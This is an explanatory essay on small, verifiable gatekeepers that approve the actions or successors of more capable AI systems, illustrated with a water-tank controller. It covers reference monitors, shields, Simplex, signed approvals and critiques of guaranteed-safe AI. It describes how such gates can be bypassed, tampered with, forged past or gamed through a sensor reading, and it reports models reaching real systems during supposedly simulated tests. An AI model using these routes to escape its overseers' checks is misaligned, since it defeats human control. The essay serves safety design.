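# Small verifiable gatekeepers for more capable AI successors

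## What a gatekeeper is and what has to be trusted

A gatekeeper is a small program that decides whether a more capable or less understandable system may act. That system can propose an action, new software or a replacement for itself, but nothing takes effect until the gatekeeper approves it. Researchers in computer security, mathematical logic and AI safety have worked on versions of this arrangement, mostly under other names.

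People need a gatekeeper when they have to approve work that they cannot follow. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the plan of a research programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), observes that AI agents can now produce more software in an hour than a human team once produced in several months, and that people's ability to check it lags behind. In one case an AI model rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which would have taken human engineers between two and 17 weeks. Reading every line would use up much of the time saved. If a system plans better than its reviewers, reading its work may not help much anyway. *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) points out that one can reason only abstractly about a more powerful reasoner, because a reviewer able to predict its every step would already be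 as capable as it is.

A weak judge can still be useful, because checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. Someone who could never factor a very large number can still check two proposed factors by multiplying them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to safety proofs. Finding an algorithm and a proof that it meets a requirement may be very hard, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can verify the proof. People then need to understand only that code, not the system or the proof.

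Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, conclude that people can demand safety proofs even from an inscrutable AI, and can check them without knowing whether the AI shares their aims. This seems right, since the validity of a proof does not depend on who wrote it, but much of the difficulty lies in determining whether the proven statement is the one people needed.

### A water tank and the basic terms

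Take a tank that must always hold between 10 and 100 units of water. At each step a controller adds between 0 and 5 units, and demand, which nobody can predict, removes between 2 and 4:

next level = current level + inflow − demand

A simple controller runs the tank today, and its engineers understand it. A developer now offers a learned controller, a neural network that may waste less water or energy but whose workings nobody can interpret. The question is whether the learned controller should replace the simple one.

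| Term | Meaning | In the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Whatever produces the thing up for approval; it may be far more capable than the gatekeeper, and nobody has to trust it | The developer's training system |
| Successor | A system meant to replace or extend the one now running | The learned controller |
| Gatekeeper | The component whose approval a proposal needs before it takes effect | The program that operates the switch between the two controllers |
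| Specification | The precise condition that a proposal must meet | The level stays between 10 and 100 at every step |
| World model | The mathematical description of the surroundings, relative to which the gatekeeper checks the specification | The equation above, with its limits on inflow and demand |
| Certificate | Finite evidence, supplied with a proposal, that a simple program can check | A proof that the learned controller keeps the level in range whatever the demand |
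| Checker | The part of the gatekeeper that tests a certificate and answers yes or no | A routine that goes through the proof step by step |
| Fallback | The simple, already trusted behaviour that applies after a refusal | The old controller carries on |
| Soundness | Never approving what the specification forbids | No controller that could let the level fall below 10 gets the switch |
| Completeness | Never refusing what the specification allows | Every controller that keeps the level in range gets the switch |
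| Trusted computing base | Everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold | The checker, its computer and compiler, the level sensor, the switch |

The gatekeeper could also approve or reject each inflow separately. The learned controller would then be the proposer, and each valve setting would be a proposal.

Verifying safety usually requires a world model as well as a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that without a world model one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, and safety usually concerns outcomes. An engineer could confirm from the learned controller alone that it never orders more than 5 units, but to show that the tank never runs low, the engineer also needs the equation and the limits on demand. ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes a certificate as an efficiently checkable argument that a controller, composed with a world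 model, satisfies its specification.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) notes that a gate is trivially sound if it rejects every update and trivially complete if it accepts every update. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) defines a gate as sound if g(θ) = accept always implies S(θ) = safe, where θ is the proposed system, g(θ) is the gate's verdict and S(θ) is whether the system is actually safe. To exclude the gate that rejects everything, the paper also requires a self-improving system to keep accepting improvements without end, at whatever rate. This requirement is very weak, since a gate that accepted one improvement per century would meet it. The operator of a real tank will also care how often the gate rejects a good controller. But the two kinds of error are rarely equally serious, because a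 wrong approval may empty the tank, whereas a wrong rejection only leaves it with a less efficient controller.

The consequences of a refusal depend on the fallback. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026) proves that its controller applies only feasible actions, whatever the source of the proposals. Each proposed action either passes a trusted verifier or is replaced by a repair that has passed the same verifier. The proof assumes that such a repair always exists. The safety of the tank depends on a similar assumption, that the gatekeeper always refuses while the water is still at a level from which the simple controller can keep it in range.

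### Trusted and trustworthy

Computer security distinguishes trusted components from trustworthy ones. In *Design Patterns for Building Secure Systems*, a set of Berkeley lecture notes, Wagner calls a component trusted if it could violate the security goals by misbehaving, and trustworthy if people would be justified in relying on it. The trusted computing base must include everything that could break the security guarantee, and good design keeps it as small as possible.

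Wagner's example is an archive of government email from which nobody can later delete a message. If every desktop computer keeps its own copies, the trusted computing base includes all those machines, their software and everyone who administers them. Suppose instead that a printer in a locked room prints each message on a continuous roll of paper, and a ratchet stops the roll from turning backwards. The printer does not have to be trusted, because it cannot overwrite what has already scrolled past. Only the ratchet and the lock on the room have to be trusted. A gatekeeper constrains a powerful AI system roughly as the ratchet constrains the printer.

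Size matters because longer programs tend to contain more errors. Wagner gives an industry rate of one to five defects per thousand lines of code, or 100 to 500 in a program of 100,000 lines. At that rate, a 300-line checker would start with about one defect or none, and people can reasonably hope to find any defect it has. But the checker is only part of the trusted computing base. The compiler that translates it and the processor that runs it are far larger, and even the most careful proof about the tank could not be relied on if the level sensor were faulty.

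### Where the idea comes from

Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access a program makes and is small enough to analyse and test completely. In the same decade, the designers of a proof program called LCF made every theorem pass through a small kernel, so the validity of accepted proofs depended on that kernel, however elaborate the software that searched for them. Davis's *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (2009) names Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light among the later systems built this way. Proof-carrying code, which Tegmark and Omohundro trace to a 1998 thesis by George Necula, required the supplier of a program to deliver a proof with it. Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised reasoning agents, then applied the same division of labour to agents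 that modify themselves. Kumar and Fallenstein pair an untrusted "suggester" with a simple "verifier" that falls back on a default action when the proof fails. The proposals of 2023 and 2024, from Tegmark and Omohundro and from Dalrymple and colleagues, extend this approach to advanced AI in general. The earlier work mostly concerned properties internal to a computer, such as which program may read which file. The newer proposals call for guarantees about power grids, laboratories and people, which require someone to write a world model.

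### A small checker and an analysing AI

The word "gatekeeper" can also refer to a much larger system. In *Safeguarded AI*, the first version of the ARIA programme's plan, Dalrymple (2024) describes the gatekeeper as "a targeted AI whose job is to fully understand" what an autonomous agent does in the real world, and to keep the agent within agreed limits. This gatekeeper has three AI components, each built on the most advanced models available. The first develops a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and the specifications that go with it. The second searches for proofs and produces certificates. The third retrains a powerful model into a neural network that is easier to verify. A separate program checks the certificates, and Dalrymple wants this program to be formally verified, meaning that its code has been mathematically proved correct.

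Only that last program is easy to audit. The analysing AI is at least as opaque as the systems it is supposed to judge, so it is safer to treat it as another proposer than as a gatekeeper. A smaller program must then accept or reject its models, specifications and proofs.

How much the analysing AI's mistakes matter depends on its job. If it fails to find a proof that exists, the gatekeeper refuses a good controller, which is a loss of completeness. If it offers a faulty proof, a correct checker rejects it. A mistake in the world model is worse. Suppose the AI studies the tank's records and wrongly concludes that demand never exceeds 3 units. It could then produce a valid proof that does not apply to the real tank, and the checker would accept it. For this reason, Dalrymple requires teams of people to audit the mathematical models before anyone treats them as ground truth. *A list of core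 AI safety problems*, a forum post that sets out the same approach, gives a reason to think they can: scientific principles and requirements are generally much simpler than engineering blueprints, so people who could not check a superhuman plan might still check what the plan has to achieve. That is plausible for a tank or a power grid, but much less clear for an AI system that advises the public, where even "harm" is hard to define.

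The programme has since moved towards the small checker. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because it expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. It put the money into tools instead, including tools that let an AI write code together with a proof that a trusted kernel can verify. In Ammann's version, AI does the hard work of search "while the checker stays small and trusted".

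### The trusted-component problem

A gatekeeper moves trust from a large system to a small one, but the small one still has to be trustworthy. Davis asks of proof software, "who verifies the verifier?" The problem is wider for gatekeepers, because someone has to show that the component is correct, that nothing can bypass it, and that it stays within its remit, the set of decisions and interventions it is permitted to make. This trusted-component problem reduces to five questions.

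1. Can the gate be avoided? If the learned controller can reach the valve through a maintenance connection, or if a technician can flip the switch by hand, the checker's verdict makes no difference.

2. Is the specification right? A proof covers what the specification and the world model describe and nothing else. If a burst main can draw off 6 units a step, a controller with a flawless certificate can still run the tank dry. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and their surrounding assumptions as AI takes over the labour of proof, which makes them the part that people most need to read.

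3. Is the checker correct? Davis names three ways in which a computer-checked proof can mislead. The machine may make an error, which repeated runs on computers of different design make less likely. The logic may be faulty, which is a matter for mathematicians to examine. Or the program may accept invalid proofs, and here the large provers that people find most useful are the hardest to vouch for.

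4. Can it approve its own replacement? Sooner or later someone will want a faster checker, or one that accepts more kinds of proof. Davis compares a prover that verifies itself to a person answering the question "Do you ever lie?" Kumar and Fallenstein add an obstacle from logic: by results of Gödel and Löb, a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot adopt the general principle that whatever it proves is true, and an agent that wants to rely on a successor's proofs seems to need that principle.

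5. Does it keep to its powers? The tank's gatekeeper has one decision to make, which of two controllers runs. If its code also allowed it to set the valve itself, redraw the range from 10 to 100 or hold back a controller for reasons outside the specification, a faultless proof checker would be sitting inside a dangerous gatekeeper. Tegmark and Omohundro propose "meta-contracts" for a related purpose, formal rules on how anyone may create or change the rules that the hardware enforces, with a voting procedure as one example. Someone still has to write those rules, and to decide who gets a vote.

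## Placing the gate so that nothing acts without passing it

Someone who builds a gatekeeper has to choose whether it will check each action just before it takes effect, check a whole program before it runs, or check a successor once and then hand over control for good. For the water tank, these options mean approving each inflow, the learned controller in its present form, or the controller along with whatever retraining later turns it into.

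### Actions, programs and successors

Checking single actions requires the least evidence. The tank's gate needs only the current level, the proposed inflow and some arithmetic, regardless of how the controller works inside. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about "shields", gates that sit between a learning system and its surroundings. The effort of building a shield depends on the specification and a simplified model of the surroundings, not on the learner's complexity. However, the gate must work fast enough at every step and always have a safe alternative available. It also checks only what the specification covers, so a controller could pass every test while keeping the tank close to its lower limit all summer, leaving the town no reserve for a fire.

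Approving a program once removes the delay at each step, but the evidence then has to cover everything the program could do. For the learned controller, that means every level from 10 to 100 and every possible demand. Sometimes no such evidence exists. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that if every approval must rest on finite evidence that a machine can check, no set of rules can approve all the safe programs without also approving an unsafe one. A gate on actions avoids this limit because it only has to recognise and block a forbidden operation when the program attempts it, not predict whether the program ever will. But blocking can enforce only prohibitions, so it cannot ensure that a program eventually answers every request, even if the specification requires it.

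Approval of a program can also become outdated. If the learned controller keeps learning after deployment, or downloads new code, the program that runs next month is not the one the gate approved.

Approving a successor permanently requires no further work, but it leaves more unchecked than any other placement of the gate. The evidence has to cover any system that the successor builds or becomes, and if the approval was wrong, nothing remains to stop the consequences. Suppose the tank holds 12 units. If a gate checks each action and wrongly allows an inflow of 0, the level may drop to 8, but the gate can require more water at the next step. A wrongly approved successor that keeps adding nothing can empty the tank in three steps.

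An operator can combine these options, and probably should for anything important. The tank's operator could require a certificate before installing the learned controller and still check every inflow afterwards. The inflow checks would catch a botched installation or a bug in the certificate checker, but not a wrong demand figure if they relied on the same world model as the certificate.

### The reference monitor

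The gate works only if nothing can take effect without passing it. Anderson worked out what this requires for computers shared by people with different security clearances, where any user might write a hostile program. The reference monitor checks each attempted access against a table of which files, devices and other programs each user and program may read, change or run. The mechanism that does this must meet three requirements: every access must go through it, nobody can tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

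Suppose the tank's engineers let a calibration program drive the valve directly, because sending its commands through the gate is slow. The calibration program can now empty the tank, even if the gate is perfect. Under Anderson's rule, any program that bypasses the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must be as tamper-proof and as thoroughly analysed as the rest of it.

Tampering is harder to notice than a bypass. If the learned controller runs on the same computer as the gate and can write to the gate's memory, it can change the lower limit from 10 to 0. The gate will still check every inflow, but against the wrong limit. The gate has to be small so that someone can verify that it has no such weakness.

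Anderson's example of a system that failed on every count was GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write data, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the confinement switched off. The operating system could not serve as the monitor itself, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many for a complete analysis, and testers had broken into it several times, which showed that it could not protect itself. A filter that reads each command from an AI agent has a similar weakness if the agent is allowed to write and run scripts, because the filter never inspects what the scripts do.

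Anderson doubted that anyone could add security to a finished system, because its designers had never planned for an attacker and nobody could find all the places that needed a check. The reference monitor also depends on the system knowing who its users are, on locks and guards protecting the equipment, on secure communications and on working hardware. For the tank, secure communications matter most. If somebody alters the sensor's signal so that a level of 12 reads as 50, the gate will approve an inflow of 0.

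### What happens after a refusal

When a reference monitor refuses to open a file, the file stays shut and usually no harm follows. Refusal can be riskier with a tank or an aircraft, because its state keeps changing. If the gate blocks a tank's inflow and does nothing else, the inflow is 0, which may be the worst choice of all. Such systems need a monitor that watches an untrusted controller and switches to a trusted backup, an arrangement that *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls "runtime assurance". The monitor needs trustworthy observations, the authority to intervene rather than just raise an alarm, and a response that is faster than the hazard.

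The classic design is Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, which combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, while a small verified component prevents it from changing, adding or deleting items and then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and the slow program guarantees a minimum speed.

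A control command is harder to judge than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether the command is correct. Simplex therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still handle the state that would result. If it could, the command goes through; otherwise Simplex rejects it. Sha finds the same principle in the Boeing 777. The aircraft's normal flight control software is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions where the secondary controller could hold it stable.

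Nobody then has to verify the complex controller, but engineers must still verify the conditions on Sha's list: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, the simple controller always runs in time, and it works despite every fault the engineers planned for. The last condition is easy to underestimate because physical damage can change how a plant responds to commands, and a simple controller that engineers verified for the undamaged plant may then fail.

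### Checking the tank one step ahead

The tank's gate can apply Sha's rule with very little arithmetic. Let x be the current level and u the proposed inflow. Demand lies between 2 and 4, so the next level lies between x + u − 4 and x + u − 2. The gate accepts u if

x + u − 4 ≥ 10 and x + u − 2 ≤ 100

Suppose the level is 12 and the learned controller proposes to add 1. If demand is 4, the level would fall to 12 + 1 − 4 = 9, so the gate rejects the proposal. The fallback adds 4 instead, which leaves between 12 and 14. The gate would have allowed an inflow of 2, because that leaves at least 10.

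Adding 4 is not safe at every level, since at level 99 with a demand of 2 it would leave 101. But a fallback that adds 4 when the level is below 50, and 2 otherwise, passes the test at every level from 10 to 100, because it never lets the level fall when it is below 50 or rise when it is 50 or above.

The gate therefore only has to look one step ahead here, without predicting what the learned controller will do later. If the level is in range now, any inflow that passes the test keeps it in range at the next step, where the fallback can again supply a safe inflow. The same argument applies to every later step.

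### When one step is not enough

The argument fails if the system can reach a permitted state that has no safe move. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a tank whose level must stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and between 0 and 1 litres a second flow out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. At 96 litres, a test that looks only one second ahead would allow the valve to open, because the level would then be at most 98. But the valve would have to stay open for two more seconds, and the level could reach 102. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore bar the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow can raise the level from 93 to at most 99.

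They find such limits by treating control as a game. The surroundings can make any move that the world model permits, the controller responds, and the controller loses if it ever breaks the specification. Before the plant starts, an algorithm works out every position from which the controller can avoid ever losing. The shield then allows exactly those actions that lead to such a position whatever the surroundings do next. For the tank with the slow valve, the game has 602 states. Most of the computation happens in advance, so the gate that runs with the plant can stay simple. Its guarantee still depends on the world model, because the controller automatically wins the game if the surroundings make a move that the model excludes.

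Larger systems have too many states for anyone to solve the whole game. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) instead tests, while the system runs, whether a backup controller could return the system within N steps to a region where the backup can keep it. A small N makes the gate refuse more good actions, because the backup has less time to return the system, and a large N takes more computation. The method also tolerates a small probability of failure at each step, and its safety bound adds these probabilities. At one step per second and a tolerance of one in a million per step, the sum reaches one in just under twelve days, and the bound then no longer guarantees anything.

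Tolerating some risk creates another difficulty, which more computation cannot remove. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that once a specification allows harm up to a set probability, no shield can guarantee safety in general without sometimes interfering with a safe controller. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two rooms a robot enters. Each room has a lever that always causes harm when pulled, and the specification allows harm with probability one half. A robot that would pull the lever in only one of the rooms stays within the limit, but a robot that would pull it in both exceeds the limit. When a robot in the left room reaches for the lever, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the right room. Whatever rule the shield follows, it will either block some robot that was within the limit or let through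 one that was not.

### Keeping the controller away from the gate

All these tests assume that the learned controller cannot reach the valve, or the gate's memory, by another route. On most computers, the operating system enforces such boundaries, and it may contain millions of lines of code. A microkernel is a much smaller core that keeps programs in separate compartments and controls how they communicate, leaving almost everything else to programs outside it. The best-known verified microkernel is seL4, which had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code when its developers completed their proof in 2009. The proof that the C code meets its specification was about 200,000 lines long and took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the tools. It assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct.

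On such a kernel, the tank's engineers could put the learned controller in one compartment and the gate in another, and give only the gate the right to use the valve. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tried this kind of separation on vehicles in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). In a 2015 exercise, attackers started with access to part of the computer system of an unmanned helicopter called Little Bird. They could not take over the rest in six weeks. According to Ammann, verified components such as seL4 also withstood sustained attack on a manned helicopter.

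These results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than the proof. Anderson argued in 1972 that when attackers fail, we learn only that those attackers failed, and the security of the system remains unknown. The proof also covers attacks that nobody thought of, so long as its assumptions hold.

Even a verified kernel enforces only the boundaries that people have set up, and a boundary that everyone assumes is closed may be open. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that its models reached real outside systems during supposedly simulated tests. So the tank's engineers should test the boundary from the inside, for instance by running a program in the learned controller's compartment that tries to move the valve.

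Isolation also depends on who controls the machine a program runs on. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* points out that the classic protections assume the program's owner also controls the layer below it. On a rented cloud server, another company runs that layer and has physical access to the hardware. Cloud companies' protected compartments can support narrow claims about what software ran, but they cannot keep out a determined cloud operator.

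### Making sure that the approved program is the one that runs

Suppose the gate approves the learned controller on Monday and the operator installs it on Tuesday. If someone changes the file overnight, the approval doesn't cover what gets installed, even though the certificate is still valid. Ammann lists this among the open problems of verification, because people who receive a proof need good reason to believe that it applies to the system in front of them.

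The usual remedy starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. Two different files can share a digest, but with a good hash function nobody can find such a pair. The gate computes the digest of the exact file it checked and signs it with a private key. The loader, the program that starts the controller, computes the digest again and verifies the signature with the matching public key. If verification fails, the fallback keeps running. The loader can rely on the gate's decision without repeating the check, even on a different machine.

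The gate should sign the program's digest together with a version number, the specification and the world model. The version number is needed because someone could otherwise reinstall an old controller that has a valid signature and a known fault. If the specification and world model were left out, an approval for one tank could pass as an approval for another. The digest should also be computed from the file that runs. If the proof is about source code, it applies to that file only if the compiler translated the code correctly.

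A signature shows that the gate approved a file, but not that the machine is running it. Attestation helps by having hardware measure the machine's software and sign the result. Unmitigated Risk argues that attestation at start-up is too weak because it shows only that the machine looked right when it started. In the article's example, a service that signs security credentials for devices produces a fresh attestation for every credential, tied to a digest of that credential and to the key of the component that requested it. The service also repeats earlier checks itself instead of relying on another component's results. For the tank, the valve would move only on a command with fresh evidence that the approved gate issued it.

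### If someone can forge the signature

Relying on signatures gives up one of the main advantages of checking proofs, which is that it does not matter who wrote them. A signature scheme is secure only until someone finds a fast enough way to forge signatures, and a more capable proposer is more likely to find one. It could then bypass the checker by signing its own approval.

Recent events make this hard to dismiss. On 5 December 2026, a joint statement by Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithm, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the weaknesses affect signatures. It describes no immediate threat to the public. It says the weaknesses do not extend to the post-quantum standards that NIST, the US standards agency,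 chose to withstand quantum computers, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies intend to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

A new gate should therefore use one of NIST's post-quantum signature schemes from the start, as the credential service that Unmitigated Risk describes already does. Post-quantum schemes can still have weaknesses, though. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presents an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme built to withstand quantum computers. The attack does not affect any system in use, but it suggests that a gate's design should not assume any one scheme will last.

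Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, draws a similar lesson from an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued on 2 December, arguing that the real measure of readiness is whether an organisation can change its algorithms. That ability is hard to reconcile with the demand that nobody be able to tamper with the gate. If engineers fix the verification routine permanently in a chip, attackers cannot alter it, but the engineers cannot repair it when the algorithm fails. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the NSA's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. According to Ishikiriyama (2026), in *The NSA Urges Faster PQC Migration*, the agency's top priorities include the hardware where a device's chain of checks begins and the signing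 of firmware, a device's built-in software.

Making the signature algorithm updatable creates a risk, because anyone who can replace the verification routine can in effect replace the gate. One precaution is to require two signatures based on unrelated mathematics, so that a forger has to break both. If the gate and the controller share a machine, engineers may not need signatures. The gate can keep the approved file in memory that only the gate can write to, and start the controller from there.

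## Writing the specification the gatekeeper enforces

Even a gate that nothing can bypass enforces only what people wrote down, including their mistakes. For the tank, they wrote a rule that the level must stay between 10 and 100 and an equation that predicts the next level from the inflow and the demand. Much of the disagreement about gatekeepers for advanced AI is over whether anyone could write an equivalent rule and predictive model for a power grid, a laboratory or a conversation.

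### What the specification and the world model must contain

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that it meets a specification within a world model. The specification defines which effects are acceptable and how much risk of unacceptable effects people will tolerate. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where it can't be exact, it should err toward including too many possible effects.

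For the tank, the guarantee might be that, as long as demand stays within its limits, the probability that the level leaves the range 10 to 100 during the next year is at most p. So far p has been zero. If the pump sometimes fails, zero may be unattainable, and someone has to choose p. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have the public deliberate over such figures.

The model should treat pump failure and water demand differently. Maintenance records may support a probability that the pump fails. Nobody has a trustworthy probability for how much water residents will use, so the model specifies only that demand lies between 2 and 4, and the proof has to hold for every sequence of demands within those limits. Computer scientists call this treatment of demand nondeterminism. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest it for human behaviour in general, because a model that predicted people accurately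 would itself be a general AI that probably nobody could audit.

Harm is harder to define than a water level. In an example from the original programme plan, Dalrymple limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Under such a rule, a drought that would have emptied the tank anyway does not count against the learned controller. But how strict the rule is depends on what "nothing" means. If it means a closed valve, the tank runs dry by itself, so almost any controller looks harmless. The test is much stricter if "nothing" means leaving the old controller running.

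Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models and specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked. World models range from level 0, which means having none, to level 5, where the specification has to hold in every possible world. Opaque learned simulators are at level 1, and models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3. Specifications range from level 0 to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. The tank's rule is at level 3, a handwritten specification of one limited property. A rule in ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets is only at level 2.

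### The gap between specification and intention

Zac Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four layers in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*: the properties people care about, the specification, the implementation and reality. Each step from one to the next can go wrong. The town wants never to run out of water, the specification requires a water level between 10 and 100, the implementation is the controller's code for choosing inflows, and reality is the water itself. A proof shows that the code meets the specification, but not that the specification captures what the town wants or that the real water behaves as the code assumes.

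The first gap widens when a capable system optimises against the specification. Suppose the engineers write the rule about the sensor's reading instead of the water level. A controller trained to save water might discover that short, violent bursts of inflow make waves at the sensor and push the reading up. It could then keep the reading above 10 while the tank runs low. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate when the system it constrains plans well. They also require a specification that the system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing further. A range from 10 to 100 meets this requirement, unlike "as much water as possible".

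Specifying the whole system is sometimes easier than specifying its parts. Nobody can write down exactly what it means for a car's vision software to recognise a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to formalise. The difficulty then moves to the world model, which has to describe pedestrians and how they appear to the cameras.

### From a model to a running system

In *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), ARIA committed £59 million over four years to showing that this could work in practice. One of its examples was balancing Britain's electricity grid, a task that cost £7 billion in 2022/3.

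In Dalrymple's planned workflow, AI models would first help grid engineers turn drawings, measurements and scientific papers into a mathematical model, which teams of people would audit. Groups affected by the system would deliberate about acceptable risk, and experts would express the result as a formal specification. Developers would then train a controller. Whenever the verifier found a case in which the controller broke the specification, they could add that case to the training data. Next, an AI would search for a proof about the finished controller, typically that if condition A holds at time t₀, the probability that condition B holds at time t₁ lies within a stated range. A separate checker would test the proof, and people would decide whether to deploy. Once the controller was running, a monitor would compare incoming data with the model, and a simpler backup would take over if verification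 failed.

Only the human audit and, later, the monitor can catch a bad model.

### A correct check in a wrong model

Suppose the tank's sensor reads 3 units high, but the world model assumes it is accurate. When the true level is 10, the sensor reads 13. The learned controller proposes to add 1. The gate subtracts the largest possible demand, 4, gets 13 + 1 − 4 = 10, and approves. The true level can now fall to 10 + 1 − 4 = 7. The checker worked correctly, so a machine-checked proof of the gate's code would not have caught the false assumption about the sensor.

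This error is limited because the gate keeps the reading at 10 or above, so the true level never falls below 7. A wrong figure for demand can be far worse. The burst main that draws off 6 units a step would empty the tank even with the valve fully open.

The engineers can allow for a doubtful sensor by putting the doubt into the model. If the reading r may be wrong by up to 3 units in either direction, the gate should accept an inflow u only if

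(r − 3) + u − 4 ≥ 10 and (r + 3) + u − 2 ≤ 100

which means that r + u must lie between 17 and 99. At a reading of 13 the gate now refuses to add 1, and the fallback adds 4, so the level can't fall. The cost is that the gate also refuses inflows of 1, 2 and 3 when the sensor happens to be right, although all of them would have been safe.

To stay sound when the sensor error can be as large as e, the gate must require r + u to lie between 14 + e and 102 − e. Once e exceeds 44, no number satisfies both conditions, so the gate rejects everything the learned controller proposes and becomes useless.

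### The case against guarantees about the physical world

Andrew Dickson thinks the uncertainty really is that large for the AI risks people worry about most. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) discusses the Perseverance Mars lander, where engineers used formal verification to show that the software would not fail because of its own bugs. They proved nothing about the landing, or even about a short circuit in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

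Most of the models needed for systems other than engineered machines do not exist. Dalrymple and colleagues list DNA synthesis as a possible application, in which a verifier would keep the risk from each requested sequence below a conservative bound. Dickson replies that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the body together, over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

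Other harms are hard even to state. A chatbot's answer might end up in a political speech or an email to a stranger, so nobody knows whose mind the world model should include. It is also unclear what the specification would forbid, since a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context.

A perfect model would also need data about the present state of the world. Dickson gives the example of a Google project that took years to map about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. Dickson objects that this point deserves more than a footnote, since collecting such facts is often the hardest and most expensive part of building a model.

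Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and that this effort might be better spent asking directly what could go wrong. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes verifiable world models in its agenda but describes them as still challenging to construct.

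### How far the replies succeed

Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, answered these critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann mainly argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that specifies only that the temperature stays below 50 degrees may be true, and may be all that a safety proof needs. This largely answers the objection about initial conditions in cases like the tank, where the gate needs only limits on the level rather than its exact value.

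It doesn't show that useful limits exist for a human body. For viruses, Ammann suggests the shortcut of checking every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus enter a cell, it can't infect anyone. The test would wrongly block some gene therapies, which is acceptable in a conservative rule. But Ammann grants that the wider screening system is too hard for current capabilities, and Dickson had already pointed out that someone could cause harm another way, by inserting DNA into a cell with gene-editing tools. Hatfield-Dodds, replying to Ammann, called it "risible" to claim that sound approximations could be feasible without being vacuous. That goes too far for tanks and power grids, but the critics are right about biology until somebody produces a sound approximation that isn't vacuous.

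Steve Omohundro's reply is better because it changes the specification. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted DNA sequences, and the gatekeeper would only check whether a requested sequence is on it. A small program can do that without any model of the human body. Omohundro explains that his proposal with Tegmark never required a machine to work out which DNA is safe. The board may still make mistakes, and completeness suffers greatly because researchers who want a new sequence have to wait for the board to approve it. That loss seems acceptable where a wrong approval could start an epidemic.

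Ammann agrees with the critics that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety in it. In Ammann's view, it suits fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as supply chains and electrical grids. Dalrymple had similarly required the programme's first applications to be well understood and predictable in principle. The objection about undefinable harms therefore stands, and the proposal avoids applications that involve them. This is a serious limitation, because many of the systems people most want to constrain operate by talking to people.

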